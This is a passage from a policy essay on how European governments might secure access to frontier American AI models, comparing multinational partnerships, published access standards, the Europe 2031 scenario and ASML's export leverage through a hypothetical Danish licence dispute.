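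*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) sets out another such plan. Its 29 contributors include Hatz and Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, and it is probably the memo that the Uppsala proposal draws on. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, with partners including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Both plans go further than EFAI, which is mainly for research.

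No single government could end such a partnership, but a large member could badly damage it. If half the chips were in France and a new French government withdrew them, the other members would keep the finished model but might be unable to train the next one. A founding treaty could require several years' notice of withdrawal, giving the others time to replace the chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey leave such rules undecided.

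### Published rules for access

RUSI's Louise Marie Hurel proposes published standards rather than a new laboratory or coalition. Labs and governments would agree on standards for who gets access to a frontier model, how and when. She argues that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify what the partner may do with the model. The standards would define the levels of access, the security each level requires, what triggers a review, and what a country or organisation must do to count as trusted.

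For example, a Portuguese agency that wanted to test an unreleased model would know in advance which checks its staff and computers had to pass. If a lab or the American government refused, it would have to say which requirement the agency had failed. Portugal would give up little beyond the cost of meeting the standard.

Hurel accepts that standards take a long time to write, so she would start with a shared vocabulary and minimum disclosure rules. A common standard might also help the labs, which otherwise have to negotiate with Washington one by one.

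Her proposal would work better for disputes about competence than for disputes about power. If the Americans doubted ENISA's security, the agency could fix the problem and apply again. If they wanted to punish the EU for fining an American company, a published standard would make that motive more obvious but would not stop them.

### Europe 2031 and Britain's separate deals

On 11 June, the day before the American order, Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and six colleagues published *Europe 2031*, a story in which Europe falls behind in AI. They write that they tried to make its events plausible, but that it is not a prediction.

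Hindustan Times reported that the essay argues Brexit's biggest advantage may be that Britain can "broker bilateral AI deals with Washington more easily". That line is an opinion held by British people in the essay's fictional story. In August 2030, with the EU in crisis, many of them "conclude that Brexit may have been good for one thing after all". Juijn and colleagues present no evidence that Britain gets better terms alone.

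The French edition of the story *Europe 2031* describes in detail how the United States starts to ration frontier AI in April 2029. Britain and the other Five Eyes countries get unlimited commercial access, along with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. About a hundred other countries, including most of the EU, have to share 25% of each American provider's capacity. European customers alone had been using almost that much, so their supply falls by about half.

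In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), Juijn and colleagues recommend that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each country has something the AI industry needs, so together they could demand access or safer models. The recommendations don't advise Britain or any other country to rely on separate deals.

They also want American companies to build data centres in Europe, under European law, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe would provide land, electricity and fast permits. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, calculates that their target of 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031 would require 55 gigawatts in Europe. Running all year, these data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

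### A renewal during a quarrel

Suppose Denmark's cyber-defence agency uses a restricted American model under a one-year licence that ends on 30 June. In May the Danish and American governments quarrel over Greenland.

The United States could end Denmark's access without an order like the one in June by not acting on Denmark's application before the licence expired. The table shows what Denmark's position would be under each proposal, assuming it had joined earlier.

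| Proposal | What Denmark has on 1 July | What it has a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's coalition | Whatever the Americans allow | The same |
| Grimm's domestic copy | A working model | A working model that is a year out of date |
| A model with an expiring American key | Nothing, once the key expires | Nothing |
| Multinational partnership | The partnership's own model | A newer version, probably still behind the best American ones |
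| RUSI's published standards | No access, but grounds for a public complaint | Access, if the complaint works |
| Europe 2031's data centres | A legal dispute with the operator | Depends on whether the weights are in Denmark |

Grimm's copy works best in the first few months, but Washington might never agree to a copy it could not take back. It might insist on the expiring key, or on a contract requiring Denmark to delete the weights when the licence ended. Denmark could ignore the contract, but the labs would then be much less willing to give copies to other allies.

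The data centres in Europe 2031 have a similar weakness. A Danish court could order an American operator to keep serving the agency, while the US government threatened the operator's managers with prison for doing so. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A lab could make the same promise about models. But a court case takes months, and Denmark would have no access in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order.

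One of the security principles that Hurel recommends in RUSI's standards is time-bound access, which means that permission ends unless somebody renews it. This makes sense for a contractor who needs a dangerous model for six weeks, but for an ally it creates a deadline that the Americans could exploit.

A standing licence, which NATO could seek, would remove the deadline, so the US government could no longer cut off an ally by doing nothing. A notice period of, say, two years would give the Danes time to prepare. Britain and the United States had to renew part of their 1958 agreement about once a decade until 2024, when they removed the expiry date. The US government could still break a promise to an ally, as Congress did in 1946.

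Britain's separate dealings with Washington would make the quarrel harder for Denmark, because a British government with good access of its own would have a reason not to speak up for it. If the quarrel were with Britain instead, Britain's neighbours might also stay silent.

### Could ASML deter a cut-off?

Europe's strongest bargaining asset is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, including those in American AI data centres. If the Dutch government refused export licences for these machines, chipmakers could not buy them anywhere else.

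The threat, if carried out, would take effect slowly. Installed machines would keep running, so a ban on new ones would limit the growth of chip production over a year or more. A ban on spare parts and visits by ASML's engineers would act sooner, because the machines need constant maintenance. Even that would be far slower than closing an online account. The Danish agency would lose its model on 1 July, while American labs might not notice a shortage of chips until the following year.

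A ban would also hurt Europe. ASML sold more than €30 billion of equipment and services in 2025, and its German suppliers of mirrors and lasers would suffer too. Many of the factories that use ASML's machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a country that Juijn and colleagues want in their coalition would be among the first harmed. The same factories make the chips for Europe's planned computing centres. In the longer term, every customer would have a reason to fund a rival to ASML.

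The United States could retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the Commerce Department blocked exports of these light sources, ASML could not finish any new machines. Washington already has a good deal of influence over the company. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send an EUV machine to China.

A ban would have to come from the Netherlands, which might not want to risk its own access for Denmark's sake. In the 2029 chapters of Europe 2031, the Americans give the Dutch unlimited access, and the Dutch then vote against retaliating under the EU's anti-coercion instrument. The instrument is a real law that lets the Union answer economic pressure with measures such as tariffs and limits on intellectual-property rights. In the story, the proposed measures include restricting ASML's exports and services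 to chip factories in Arizona.

In the story, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states vote against, Italy abstains, and the measure falls short of the required majority. But a qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the EU's population. These seven countries have only about 28% of the population, so the measure would pass if all the others voted in favour. For it to fail, another large country, such as Spain, would also have to vote against or abstain. European unity may therefore be a little less fragile than in the story.

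Its last chapter assumes a bleaker case, in which the United States demands control of ASML in March 2031 and threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI. Europe can't credibly threaten a ban in return, because the Americans have built up enough machines and repair skills to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without frontier models. Nobody can know whether that will be true in 2031. Europe's threat would be much stronger if American labs were still desperate for more chips and had no such reserve.

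Europe's other sources of leverage have similar drawbacks. European investors hold $15 trillion in American financial assets, according to Besch and Varma's *US Power in Europe*. Most belong to private investors, and a mass sale would reduce the value of whatever they had not yet sold. European customers also bring the labs a lot of revenue, but in Europe 2031 this gives the EU little influence because computing power is so scarce that the labs can sell the same capacity to Americans. If chips became plentiful, losing European customers would cost the labs much more.

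Britain once had a similar bargaining asset, a claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans needed after the Second World War. In 1948 Britain let the Americans have nearly all the ore for two years in return for a limited exchange of technical information, which proved disappointing. The Dutch might get better terms, because ASML's machines are harder to replace than uranium, which the Americans later found elsewhere.

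An ASML ban is most credible as a response to a long cut-off of the whole EU, when Europe would have less to lose by retaliating, and would be a poor response to one Danish agency's licence not being renewed. European governments would probably gain more if they used ASML as leverage while relations were good, for example by offering long-term guarantees of machines and maintenance in return for model licences that do not need renewal.
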